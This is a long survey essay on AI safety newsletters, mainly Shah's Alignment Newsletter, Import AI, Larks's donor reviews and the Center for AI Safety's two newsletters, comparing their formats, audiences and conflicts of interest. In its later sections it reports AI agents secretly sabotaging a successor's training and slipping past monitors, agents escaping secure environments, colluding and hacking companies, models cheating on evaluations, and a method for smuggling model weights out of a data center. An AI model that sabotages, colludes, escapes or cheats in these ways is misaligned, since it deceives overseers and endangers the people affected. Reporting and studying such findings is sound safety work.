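# The Alignment Newsletter and the AI safety newsletters that ran beside it and after it

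## What the Alignment Newsletter did and why it stopped

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication about research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Rohin Shah wrote most of it between April 2018 and July 2022. He started it as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and later joined the AI company DeepMind. In each issue he summarized recent work and usually added an opinion. The newsletter was one of several digests in the field that regularly selected and described new research for people who would not read all of it. Others include Jack Clark's Import AI, the annual reviews by a donor who writes as Larks, and the two newsletters of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Their makers had different ideas about what a digest should do and for whom.

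In 2018, anyone following alignment research had to look in several places. Academics posted papers, individuals and companies wrote on blogs, and much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research that opened that year. Shah searched blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for sifting new papers. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he wrote that he kept seeing controversy instead of research on Twitter and that Arxiv Sanity had more or less stopped working for him, and he asked readers where else to look.

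### From internal email to public newsletter

The newsletter began at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where someone at a seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to the group. Shah already looked for new papers for his own use, so he offered to do it all himself. He added a quick summary of each paper and advice on who should read it, since that would save his colleagues more time than a list alone.

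He tried the format within CHAI for just under two months. By the fourth internal email he found he could not summarize every link, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the entries into more categories. On April 9, 2018, he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient. The second issue had 141 subscribers.

Shah started slowly on purpose. He thought people have a limited willingness to try new things, and that a string of failed alignment newsletters would make readers ignore the next one. So he privately committed to at least six months of issues, as long as most other people found them valuable. He later changed this to a rolling promise that if he decided to stop, he would keep writing for three more months and work out what should happen to the newsletter.

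### One entry, taken apart

A good example comes from issue 173 (July 2022), which Robert Miles also read aloud for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. It covers a paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues on how large a language model to train, and on how much text, when the amount of computation is fixed.

Shah said in 2021 that an article had to contain an idea new to the newsletter, with decent evidence that the idea was true or useful, and that he looked for a plausible way it could help an alignment researcher. General progress in machine learning qualified because he thought people working on alignment need a good picture of how AI develops. The "highlights" at the top of an issue, where Hoffmann's paper appeared, were for articles he thought most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading.

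Shah began the summary with the paper's result: developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Hoffmann's team built a model called Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and trained it on four times as much data. Chinchilla took the same amount of computation to train and did better on a wide range of measures. Shah then told readers they could safely skip to his opinion, and went on with the mathematics for those who kept reading.

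Suppose that the best number of parameters $N$ and the best amount of data $D$ both grow as powers of the computing budget $C$:

$N(C) = k_N C^a$ and $D(C) = k_D C^b$

Training computation is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so $a + b = 1$. Shah explained his favorite of the paper's three methods for estimating $a$. For a fixed budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes on as much data as the budget allowed and plotted each model's final error against its size. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to these results gave the best size for that budget. They repeated this for other budgets and fitted a curve through the lowest points, which gave an $a$ of 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46. At 0.5, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data. An earlier paper had put $a$ at 0.74, which would mean a model 5.5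 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data.

In the opinion that followed, Shah asked how the result should change forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Someone who simply extrapolates progress should expect it sooner, since the same amount of computation now produces a better model. But some forecasters start from an estimate of how many parameters such a system would need, then calculate how much computation it would take to train. They might expect it later, because a model of any given size now seemed to need more training than they had assumed.

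Shah deliberately kept his summaries separate from his opinions. He limited each summary to what the paper's authors would agree with, and usually left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central to the work. He put his own beliefs in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both before publication.

Shah kept the newsletter's entries in a spreadsheet. Each row held one entry, with its category and the name of whoever had summarized it, and a script he had written turned new rows into an issue. The script gave an error if a row had an opinion but no summary. In 2019 he told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet who happened to send out a weekly log of the changes.

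### Advertisements and explanations

Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An advertisement gives the problem and the results, so the reader can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation, such as the Chinchilla entry, also gives the insight that produced the results, defines the jargon and adds examples, so the reader can learn the main idea without opening the paper.

Shah's summaries began as advertisements for papers, but he moved steadily away from that approach. By 2019 he wanted his longer summaries to be more useful than a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion together. By 2021 he was giving whole issues to single topics. The one clear regret in his first-year review was that he hadn't studied other newsletters, such as Import AI, before he started. He thought he could then have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the beginning.

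In 2019 Shah said opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, but readers later rated them below the ordinary summaries. In his 2021 survey, which received 66 responses, summaries scored 4.27 out of 5, opinions 3.95 and the single-topic issues 3.88, the lowest of any component. The last score surprised him because people had gone out of their way to praise those issues. The newsletter as a whole scored 4.47, higher than any of its parts, which Shah took to mean that different people subscribed for different parts.

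### Six jobs

It helps to separate those parts, because another publication could take over some of them and leave the rest.

- Shah selected new work often, weekly for most of the run. The most common remark in the 2021 survey was that this helped readers stay abreast of the field.
- He wrote summaries that could stand in for a paper.
- He gave the opinion of a researcher who had not done the work. Authors naturally think their own ideas important, he argued, and many papers aim more at looking impressive than at conveying facts, so an outsider's view helps readers judge how much a result matters. He admitted that his own posts went without this check.
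- He covered forum posts alongside papers. Issue 171 opens with a long dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, which Shah cut down to numbered arguments and replies before saying where he disagreed with Yudkowsky.
- He kept a public, searchable database of every summary. A researcher who came across an unfamiliar paper could look it up there, or collect everything in a category for a literature review. Shah used it a couple of times a week himself. It had gaps: nothing from before 2018, and little of the mathematical work known as agent foundations, which he found hard to understand.
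- He helped newcomers learn the field without a mentor. He had not expected much from this at first and later became less sure. One college student commented on the retrospective that looking up whatever was unclear in a summary had already built up a useful base of knowledge.

The newsletter covered a wide range of topics. Shah's index of its issues on LessWrong, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), includes regulatory markets, theories of economic growth and a benchmark in the video game Minecraft.

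### Readers, hours and helpers

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019, 2,443 in April 2021 and, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, over 2,600 by May 2022. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good.) Shah guessed in 2019 that the whole field had 100 or 200 researchers, so most subscribers had to be from outside it. He drew 25 names from the list at random to find out who was subscribing. Six were researchers with no visible interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and he could not easily trace another five. Nearly everyone he did not already know had subscribed for reasons he could not work out.

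The share of subscribers who opened an issue fell from just over 50% in 2019 to about 39% in 2021, and the share who clicked on a link fell from 10–15% to about 4%. The number of opens per issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, while clicks stayed near 100. Shah suggested that many readers might be reading the explanations instead of the papers, which would fit this pattern. His other reasons were that he was covering fewer items per issue and that some subscribers had probably just lost interest.

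In 2019, each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work. Shah did about 15 of those hours, and two volunteers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, did the rest. He would have done some of the reading anyway, so he separately counted the hours he spent only because the newsletter existed. These came to 300 to 400 in the first year, about as many as he had put into two research projects combined. Each issue took him no longer than before, but the extra hours had doubled, from four or five a week to between eight and ten, because he no longer wanted to read as many papers for his own benefit.

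Readers proposed ways to reduce the workload. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, one suggested a small publishing organization and thought editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah doubted this, replying that full-time work would roughly double the length of each issue and that people already did not read all of it. He also thought a full-time researcher like himself did more good by doing safety research than by summarizing other people's.

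By August 2019 the newsletter was coming out every two weeks and Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) asked for people likely to write at least 20 summaries each, possibly for pay. Besides lacking time, he wrote that his own views had grown idiosyncratic and that he had become worse at reading a post from its author's perspective. The next month, in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), CHAI announced that the newsletter had eight active summarizers, the option of pay for everyone who helped, and a new publisher, Georg Arndt, to put the issues together.

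The scheme worked for a while. The newsletter went back to a weekly schedule, and Shah found the new writers easier to train than he had expected. But by April 2021 more than half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again doing most of the work. He would have had to recruit repeatedly to keep the scheme going, and he chose not to, though he still considered it a success.

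### The rule against strong criticism

Shah decided at the outset not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He expected such criticism would often be wrong. When a paper or research agenda left him with a bad impression, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion. He also did not want to alienate people, and he worried about information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, without checking it themselves. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so one of his mistakes could become a consensus.

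He admitted that the rule had drawbacks. A writer who withholds some of his views is more likely to mislead readers by accident, and disagreement is one of the main ways research advances. He answered the second point by saying that people could argue on the Alignment Forum, in conversation, or in the internal edition that his colleagues at CHAI still received. His script kept strong critiques in that edition and removed them from the public one.

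Shah was not too worried about the danger of a cascade, because each issue covered too much for any single idea to stick, and because the view he had pushed most often, his opposition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk, had clearly not taken over. One commenter added that readers could see which part was opinion. Shah replied that this is also true of journalism, yet people still agree with journalists uncritically. He did worry that a researcher in one area might trust him too readily about another. The commenter proposed having two contributors give different opinions on the same paper, which looks like the strongest suggestion in the exchange.

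The rule may also have led readers to send him fewer corrections. He received a comment on the content only once every three or four weeks, and he thought this was the main reason he knew of so few mistakes. One reader said that correcting him was less urgent because he didn't express strong negative opinions.

The same silence made it hard for him to judge what the newsletter was worth. In 2019 he wrote that the gain to his own and CHAI's reputation would not have justified the hours. He believed the newsletter was worthwhile because enough people in the field had thanked him for it, but he saw a real chance that he would change his mind if he understood its effects better. He was no more certain in 2021.

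### The last issues

By 2021, Shah was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own views on alignment, which had settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. He also summarized fewer articles per issue, even though the field was producing more. He warned readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field as before, though he still thought it was pretty good, and asked them not to treat his selection as a verdict on anyone's work.

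Issue 171 came out in January 2022, and issue 172 more than five months later, on July 5. In it, Shah apologized for the gap and wrote that he had been very busy and, realistically, also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to resume but would not promise a weekly schedule. The issue contained no research summaries, only job advertisements, prizes and a survey. Issue 173, which included the Chinchilla entry, came out on July 21 and was the last.

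His tiredness fits what he had been reporting since 2019. He had learned a great deal from reading widely when he was new to the field. As he learned less from it, he was writing more of each issue for other people's benefit, and the contributors who might have kept it going had gradually stopped contributing.

Shah is not known to have said later that he had stopped for good, or who might succeed him. In May 2026, his EA Forum profile still described him in the present tense as writing the newsletter. He did publish at least one more digest of a sort, but it covered his own team's work. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) summarized the team's recent research and the reasons behind it for readers of the Alignment Forum.

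## Import AI and the Larks reviews: a wider digest and a guide for donors

Two of the publications that ran beside the Alignment Newsletter were older than it. Jack Clark, then a technology journalist, started Import AI in August 2016. Larks published a review of AI safety organizations for each year from 2016 through 2021. Clark writes for a large audience that wants to follow AI as a whole, while Larks wrote for people deciding where to give money.

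### Import AI

The first issue of Jack Clark's *Import AI*, published on August 1, 2016, was a page of short notes and links on subjects such as gender bias in language data and a test of whether computers can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Safety came up from the start. Clark joked that the greatest achievement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control superintelligent machines, was inventing the term "Vingean Reflection". In issue 4, he announced that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director and would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. Issue 5 reported the founding of CHAI, where Shah would start his own newsletter less than two years later.

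Clark writes on the newsletter's subscription page that the century's greatest challenge is making a fast-moving technical world "'legible' to a large number of people". He believes that if the public knows more of what insiders know, society will build what it needs to stay stable. Shah, by contrast, mostly wrote for technical safety researchers and assumed they knew the jargon.

Import AI also has far more readers than the Alignment Newsletter had. Its *About* page gives 70,000 a week, and a newer biography, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives more than 100,000. Clark calls Import AI a weekly, and he has nearly kept to that schedule, reaching issue 482 by late 2026, or about nine issues for every ten weeks.

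The notes have grown into short articles. In *Import AI 482*, Clark covered a test of AI-written software for Huawei's chips, a test of AI agents as laboratory scientists, a new startup and a set of drone images. In each item, he says who did the work and what they did, then comments under the heading "Why this matters".

The Huawei item, for example, covers AscendGYM, which researchers in Shenzhen built to measure how well AI models can speed up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, followed by GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3. Clark commented that better kernels could help Chinese developers work around US export controls by getting more out of the chips they have. He also saw AscendGYM as an ingredient of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it lets models improve the software used to train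 and run them.

Like Shah, Clark separates the summary from the opinion. But Shah tended to ask how much a result should change a researcher's beliefs, while Clark is more interested in what it could lead to. In *Import AI 480*, Clark described a glove from Meta that records a person's hand movements and grip. He then imagined an AI running on stolen computers that paid people to wear such gloves so they could do physical jobs for it. He wrote that, with any paper, he finds it helpful to ask how an AI would use it.

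Shah regretted not having studied Import AI before he started his newsletter. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he suggested that Import AI and ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, succeeded partly because of their opinions.

Clark usually ends an issue with a short piece of science fiction called Tech Tales. The one in issue 482 is set in 2033, when humans must understand any machine invention before the machines may use it. Experts walk through enormous buildings designed to explain the inventions to them. In a note on the story's inspiration, Clark mentions the year's machine-written mathematics. He thinks people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding it than the machines spent producing it. He occasionally drops the research items. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) contains only an essay based on an Oxford lecture and a story about how the arrival of very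 powerful AI might go well.

Import AI covers safety research in some issues but not others. Issue 482 has no item mainly about alignment, but issue 481 has a detailed one on RSI Control Arena, a test built by Scale AI. The test gives an AI agent an ordinary job in training its successor and a secret side task of the kind a misaligned model might pursue, such as giving the new model a hidden preference. The agents completed the side task in 135 of 374 runs, and monitoring systems did not catch all the sabotage.

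An alignment researcher could learn a good deal from that item, but would find it hard to follow the field through Import AI because so much of the newsletter is about other things. None of the items in issues 480 and 482 came from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where Shah found much of his material.

### Clark's position at Anthropic

Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, whose models he regularly writes about. He is now its Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to tell the world what it is learning as it builds frontier AI. He also owns a large share of the company. After the company listed on Nasdaq, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) estimated his wealth at $23.3 billion. Clark has pledged 80% of his equity to charity, but he can revoke the pledge.

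It helps to remember that Clark co-founded Anthropic, since he doesn't always remind readers. The lead item of issue 480 is about a startup's proof of a long-standing conjecture in quantum computing. Clark says that the startup's system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, but he doesn't mention his own connection to the company. He comments on the proof that "we are in the singularity", meaning a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

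Clark publishes results that look bad for Anthropic. According to his item on RSI Control Arena, Claude Opus 5 was one of the two most successful saboteurs, installing its side task in about half of its runs. So the main risk is probably that he overemphasizes AI's importance. Someone who helped found an AI company is likely to think AI very important, and his shares become more valuable when investors agree. The factual summaries are easier to trust than the commentary because readers can check them against the original work, which they link to. Shah had a milder conflict of interest once he joined DeepMind.

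### How Larks judged an organization

Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, compared his reviews to the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst. He wanted someone who had ignored the field all year to be able to read the review and make as well-informed a donation as possible without interviewing researchers.

The 2021 review covers work from December 2020 through November 2021. Larks grouped the research by organization and gave most papers a short paragraph with a summary and a verdict. He also tagged each paper by subject so that readers could search the document for a topic such as interpretability. He advised against reading the review from start to finish.

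After the research came the finances. Larks wanted to compare what each organization had produced with what it had spent, and he used its reserves to judge how urgently it needed money:

runway in years = cash and pledged funding ÷ next year's budget

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million, enough for 1.2 years at its planned 2022 spending of about $2 million. AI Safety Support, which coached people new to the field, had $440,000, enough for about 0.7 years at its planned budget of $650,000. Larks warned that these figures were only suggestive. He was also skeptical of charities that said they needed much more than 18 months of reserves.

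The research was harder to measure than the money. Larks concentrated on papers, partly because he found it hard to tell who deserved credit for outreach. He relied mainly on public information because he thought inside information favors one's social circle. He admitted that judging organizations by past work puts new ones at a disadvantage, but thought this was right for donors without close ties to them, since people who knew a new organization well could fund it first.

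In 2021 he also asked each organization which other one it would most like to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to individual researchers and small projects. Larks noted that some respondents might hope for grants from the fund themselves, but he thought most answers were honest.

In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint praised Larks for drawing conclusions from all this material, which he considered much harder than summarizing it. But he pointed out that the conclusions depend on knowing which research is valuable. For Flint, that meant research with "depth", which really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI, and he had no idea how to recognize it quickly. He found it hard to say which work from 2012 had mattered, even in hindsight.

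Flint also thought Larks was completely wrong about how the field would succeed. In Larks's model, researchers find and solve interesting problems, which attracts more researchers, who do the same. Flint argued that growth usually makes deep work harder, because most people are bad at ignoring the noise that comes with it. One commenter replied that the pressure to publish holds academics back more, and had heard from a researcher who hardly read other people's work anyway. Flint then narrowed his objection, saying he was happy to help anyone who wanted to work on safety but worried about using prestige to draw people in.

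His point about depth raises a serious problem for a review of this kind. Larks could divide an organization's reserves by its budget, but he had no comparable way to measure the value of the research it paid for, so his comparisons were only as reliable as his judgment of the papers.

### A decision in code

Larks hid his final choice with a simple cipher, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first. Flint admired this and was careful not to reveal the choice in his response.

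In the encoded 2021 passage, Larks wrote that he was giving to the Long-Term Future Fund and that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative would probably have been his second choice. He also wrote that many of the groups doing the best research were poor places to donate, because some were for-profit companies, some already had enough money for their plans, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them.

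At least one reader used the reviews as he intended, commenting that the 2020 edition had been a great reference when a donation-matching scheme opened and they had to evaluate more organizations quickly.

### Weak papers and conflicts of interest

Larks thought the growing field was producing a lot of poor research. He said many papers could be summed up as "just use ML to learn ethics", and peer review was extremely bad at dealing with them. The usual response was to ignore such work, which takes little effort and annoys nobody.

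Larks saw several problems with this. Weak papers could damage the field's reputation and use up scarce funding, and each reader had to discover independently that a paper was weak. Several times he had heard, only by chance, people he respected argue persuasively that work he had thought good was very bad.

Even so, he largely kept to the convention, because he did not like acting alone and was, in his words, "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse". He departed from it only by saying openly what he was doing. Shah's rule against strong criticism had a similar effect.

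Larks disagreed with some of the papers he included. Andrew Critch had described scenarios in which competition between companies pushes even well-behaved AI systems toward human extinction. Larks replied that standard economics predicts the opposite, since competition that forces companies to be efficient is good for their customers. But readers could not tell from the review which papers he had left out because he thought they were bad.

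By 2021 he had another reason to be cautious. He had once held very strict standards on conflicts of interest, but he now had many conflicts himself, including some that another ethical obligation kept him from disclosing. He candidly told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any organization in the review, but they could not tell which verdicts to discount.

### The end of the reviews

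Near the end of the 2021 review, Larks asked for a research assistant. The field had grown and he had less time, so he was spending more of it collecting scattered information and less on analysis. He wanted someone to email organizations, search their websites and fill in the spreadsheet.

Larks appears to have published no reviews for 2022 or later, and he is not known to have explained why. The most obvious reason is the workload. The reviews may also have become less useful to the donors he wrote them for. He said that growth in funding and in the number of researchers was making things harder for individual donors, and that the best work was increasingly happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where a small donation could do nothing. Other people wrote the "shallow reviews" that later surveyed the field.

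### How Shah and Larks covered the same work

Larks's annual reviews complemented the Alignment Newsletter well. Shah covered the 2019 review in issue 78 and wrote that it showed how much work he was missing. He concentrated on technical alignment, while Larks also covered many organizations that worked on other risks to humanity's survival. Shah advised readers to pick out papers from the annual review and then read his longer summaries of them in his database.

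"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, shows the difference. It lists research problems for people who work on machine learning (ML), in four groups: robustness (keeping systems working in unusual or hostile conditions), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behavior), alignment, and external safety (using ML to reduce dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks).

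Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper and one of Shah's volunteer writers, wrote both the summary and the opinion in issue 167. He explained that the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly only hinted at existential risk, so as not to put off mainstream researchers. He then told the newsletter's readers how the problems it described related to that risk.

Larks did give an outsider's view, in a few sentences. He called the paper basically an updated version of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an earlier list of the same kind. He liked the opening section and thought the paper would make a good introduction for mainstream researchers, helped by its authors' connections to Google and OpenAI, but he doubted that much of it would be new to his own readers. His review would help a donor decide how much credit to give for the paper, but would not teach a researcher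 much about the problems it lists.

Larks noticed a similar omission in another 2021 paper, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, about an AI that learns by imitating a teacher. The researchers made clear in an Alignment Forum post that the work was about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own, but the word "mesa" does not appear in the paper. Larks suspected that the academic reviewers were responsible, and complained that leaving the word out made the paper's significance much harder to understand.

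## The two newsletters of the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety publishes two newsletters with similar names. The ML Safety Newsletter summarizes technical research for people who work on machine learning. The AI Safety Newsletter reports news about AI for readers with no technical background. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, started the first in October 2021 and is a co-author of the second. On the AI Safety Newsletter's site, the center recommends the ML Safety Newsletter for "highly technical safety news". Type III Audio (2026), which distributes an audio edition of the AI Safety Newsletter, gives listeners similar advice.

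### From Shah's contributor to publisher

Hendrycks had written summaries on robustness for Shah's Alignment Newsletter, and he started his own, the ML Safety Newsletter, nine months before Shah's ended. In the first issue, he described it as part of a larger effort to build a community. He said it would come out monthly, cover empirical safety research and be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

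Shah could open an issue with a long forum dialogue because most of his intended readers already cared about alignment. Hendrycks wanted to reach researchers who might never have thought about it and who were used to judging work by experiments and benchmarks (standard tests), so he picked papers with measured results on existing systems, left out forum debates and said little about what future systems might do. He and his co-authors had been similarly careful in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and he sorted the newsletter's papers under that paper's four headings.

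### Issue 1

The first issue has three short summaries, followed by 12 more pieces of work with a line each.

The first summary covers a method that gives a vision model an extra description of each image, made of codes from a fixed set. Researchers trained the model on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and its accuracy on cartoons, origami and paintings rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. Hendrycks noted that nobody quite knew why the method worked so well. The second summary covers TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. A model with 6 billion parameters did 17% worse than one with 0.125 billion. The third is about proxy gaming, in which a system learns to score well on a rough stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Researchers found this in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic response and blood glucose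 management.

Each summary is under 100 words and is, in Shah's terms, an advertisement. Hendrycks also doesn't give his opinion separately. For example, he wrote that the TruthfulQA result shows how simple training objectives can accidentally produce misaligned models, and a reader can't tell whether this was the researchers' conclusion or his own. Shah's two-part format prevented this confusion.

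### Issue 19

The newsletter's description of itself changed as the center took it over. By issue 8, it named the Center for AI Safety instead of Hendrycks as the writer and no longer included the word "monthly". In issue 9, "palatable" became "accessible". Besides experiments, that issue included a proposal for verifying large training runs and an item on natural selection among AI systems.

Alice Blair now writes the newsletter, according to Blair's LessWrong profile. Issue 19, which Blair posted on LessWrong on March 12, 2026, covers four papers. Each entry has a one-sentence "TLDR", a summary and a comment headed "Why This Matters". An entry is roughly 250 to 300 words, about three times as long as the summaries in issue 1.

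The ML Safety Newsletter's lead item, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it had broken the company's safety policy. In a quarter of the training, GPT-5 did a task and then reported on its own compliance. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 was rewarded for an accurate confession whether or not it had broken the policy. Blair also explains that OpenAI kept this apart from ordinary training because using confessions to train away bad behavior could teach a model to hide it. The summary is close to what Shah called an explanation.

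The comment is less like Shah's. Blair wrote that the method shows promise because, whenever GPT-5 failed to report a violation, the cause was confusion and not deliberate concealment. Blair didn't ask how anyone could tell the two apart, which a skeptical researcher would want to know. The comments in issue 19 are mostly about why a result would be important if it is right, and seldom about whether it is right.

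The one-sentence versions can also overstate a paper's findings. In the TLDR for a paper on conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Blair wrote that a growing number of users are becoming disempowered, meaning that they hand over control of parts of their lives. The summary below it says only that the researchers found a rising potential for disempowerment in conversations on which users had sent feedback, and Blair noted there that actual disempowerment is hard to measure from chats alone.

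For one of the four papers, researchers from the center, Georgia Tech and Penn studied how a thief could smuggle a model's weights (its trained parameters) out of a data center that blocks large transfers. Their method compresses the model so heavily that it loses much of its ability, then repairs it with further training after the theft. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the repair took 1 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 7 trillion to train it from scratch. Blair named the center as a source of the work, but readers did not get an outsider's view of it. Hendrycks had also summarized his own paper earlier, for Shah.

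A 2025 issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Prophet Arena*, has the same format and covers three topics, all of them work by other groups. One is a benchmark that Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute built from a public competition to make AI agents misbehave. They kept 4,700 of the 1.8 million attempts. With one attack per goal, these produced between 20% and 70% of the harmful behaviors, depending on the model. Another topic is a test of how well AI systems forecast world events. It fits Hendrycks's idea of external safety, which includes using machine learning to help people make better decisions. Across the two issues, the center contributed to the work behind one of seven topics.

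### News for everyone else

The center started the *AI Safety Newsletter* in 2023. The first few issues, listed on the EA Forum, covered subjects such as policy proposals, cybersecurity and Geoffrey Hinton's views on AI risk. Hendrycks wrote several of them with colleagues. By late 2026 Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks were writing every issue, occasionally with Blair. The center reported over 23,000 subscribers in May 2026, nearly nine times as many as the Alignment Newsletter had four years earlier.

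A typical issue is the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, from July 21, 2026. It opens with new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta, and reports that the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. It then covers an open letter from economists about the disruption AI could cause and an AI-made disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. The last long item explains *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China stop training new frontier models in 2029 while they set up ways to check on each other. The issue ends with 21 short items on government, industry and civil society, including an Illinois law that requires independent audits of AI developers.

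The newsletter is good at following a story. One of those short items said that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had detected a cyberattack that an autonomous AI carried out from start to finish. Issue 78 reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) then described how OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before the attack on Hugging Face, and how members of Congress had reacted. Issue 80 covered two technical reports on the incident. A reader with no background could follow the whole affair over six weeks.

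Research gets much less space. The Center for AI Safety lists each issue's main stories in its title and subtitle. In issues 75 to 86, those stories are mostly about companies, governments, cyberattacks and campaigns. Apart from the reports on Hugging Face, the clearest example of safety research is a benchmark in issue 82 that tests how readily models cheat.

### How often they come out

The average gap between issues is the time from the first to the last, divided by one less than the number of issues.

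| Newsletter | Period | Gaps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | April 9, 2018 to July 21, 2022 | 172 | 9 days |
| ML Safety Newsletter | October 2021 to March 12, 2026 | 18 | about 3 months |
| AI Safety Newsletter | February 2 to November 24, 2026 | 18 | 16 days |

On its original monthly schedule, the ML Safety Newsletter would have reached issue 19 in April 2023, almost three years earlier than it did. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter describes it as infrequent. It sped up for a while, with issue 18 coming 62 days after issue 17 and issue 19 coming 51 days after that.

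Issue 19 may not be the latest. By late November 2026, Blair had posted nothing labeled issue 20 on LessWrong, but had published a piece in much the same format about the center's research on whether AI systems express something like pleasure and pain. Even if that piece counts as an issue, the newsletter has slowed again.

The AI Safety Newsletter has appeared more regularly. Judging by the issue numbers in its archive, the Center for AI Safety published 28 issues in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 22 in 2025. From July 21 through November 24, 2026, it published an issue every second Tuesday.

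### Two partial successors

The ML Safety Newsletter is the more obvious successor to the Alignment Newsletter. One of Shah's contributors founded it, it covers technical papers, and its recent issues put a comment after each summary. Its entries are now detailed enough that a reader who only wants a paper's main idea can read the entry instead.

But it does only part of what Shah did. It covers four papers every two or three months, which is too few to keep a researcher up to date with the field. Its comments rarely offer the independent judgment that Shah thought readers needed, and it largely leaves out the forum posts where much of the argument about alignment takes place. The center also hasn't built anything like Shah's database, so a reader looking for earlier work on a topic has to go through old issues.

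It also seems to prompt little discussion. On LessWrong, issues 17, 18 and 19 received 5, 14 and 6 points from readers' votes and three comments in all. Blair's own post about Google's Gemini 3, published the day after issue 17, received 178 points and 42 comments. This is weak evidence about the newsletter's value, since subscribers get it by email, but the difference suggests that few people on the site treat the newsletter as essential reading.

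The argument for the AI Safety Newsletter is that it serves readers who aren't researchers. Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter for researchers, but he concluded that most of his subscribers were from outside the field. Some of them may have wanted a reliable account of what was happening in AI safety more than the mathematics. The AI Safety Newsletter gives them that account in language they can follow, and it comes out far more often than the ML Safety Newsletter.

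It is a poor replacement as a digest of research, though. An alignment researcher who read every issue in 2026 would know a great deal about lawsuits and White House policy but would miss most new papers. It is more useful to newcomers. Both newsletters also point readers to the center's textbook and course, which probably teach the basics better than old summaries could but can't cover the latest papers.

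### Reporting on its own campaigns

On its *Research Projects* page, the center describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy. It therefore has its own interests in the field it reports on, and its coverage sometimes reflects them. In early 2025, issue 49 of the AI Safety Newsletter was about the center's paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, and issue 51 was about AI Frontiers, its commentary site. The center also used the last issues of 2023 and 2024 to review its own year.

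Issue 77 mentions a benchmark, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, and two articles from AI Frontiers. The writers identified the benchmark as the center's but didn't do so for the paper, and they acknowledged the center's connection to AI Frontiers only in the closing notes.

Issue 86, from November 24, 2026, shows a more serious conflict. Its main story covers Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised more than $81 billion, and the MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on the company that appeared the day before the listing. The center organized the statement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Hendrycks spoke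 to the press for the campaign and, six days after the statement appeared, co-wrote the newsletter's report on it.

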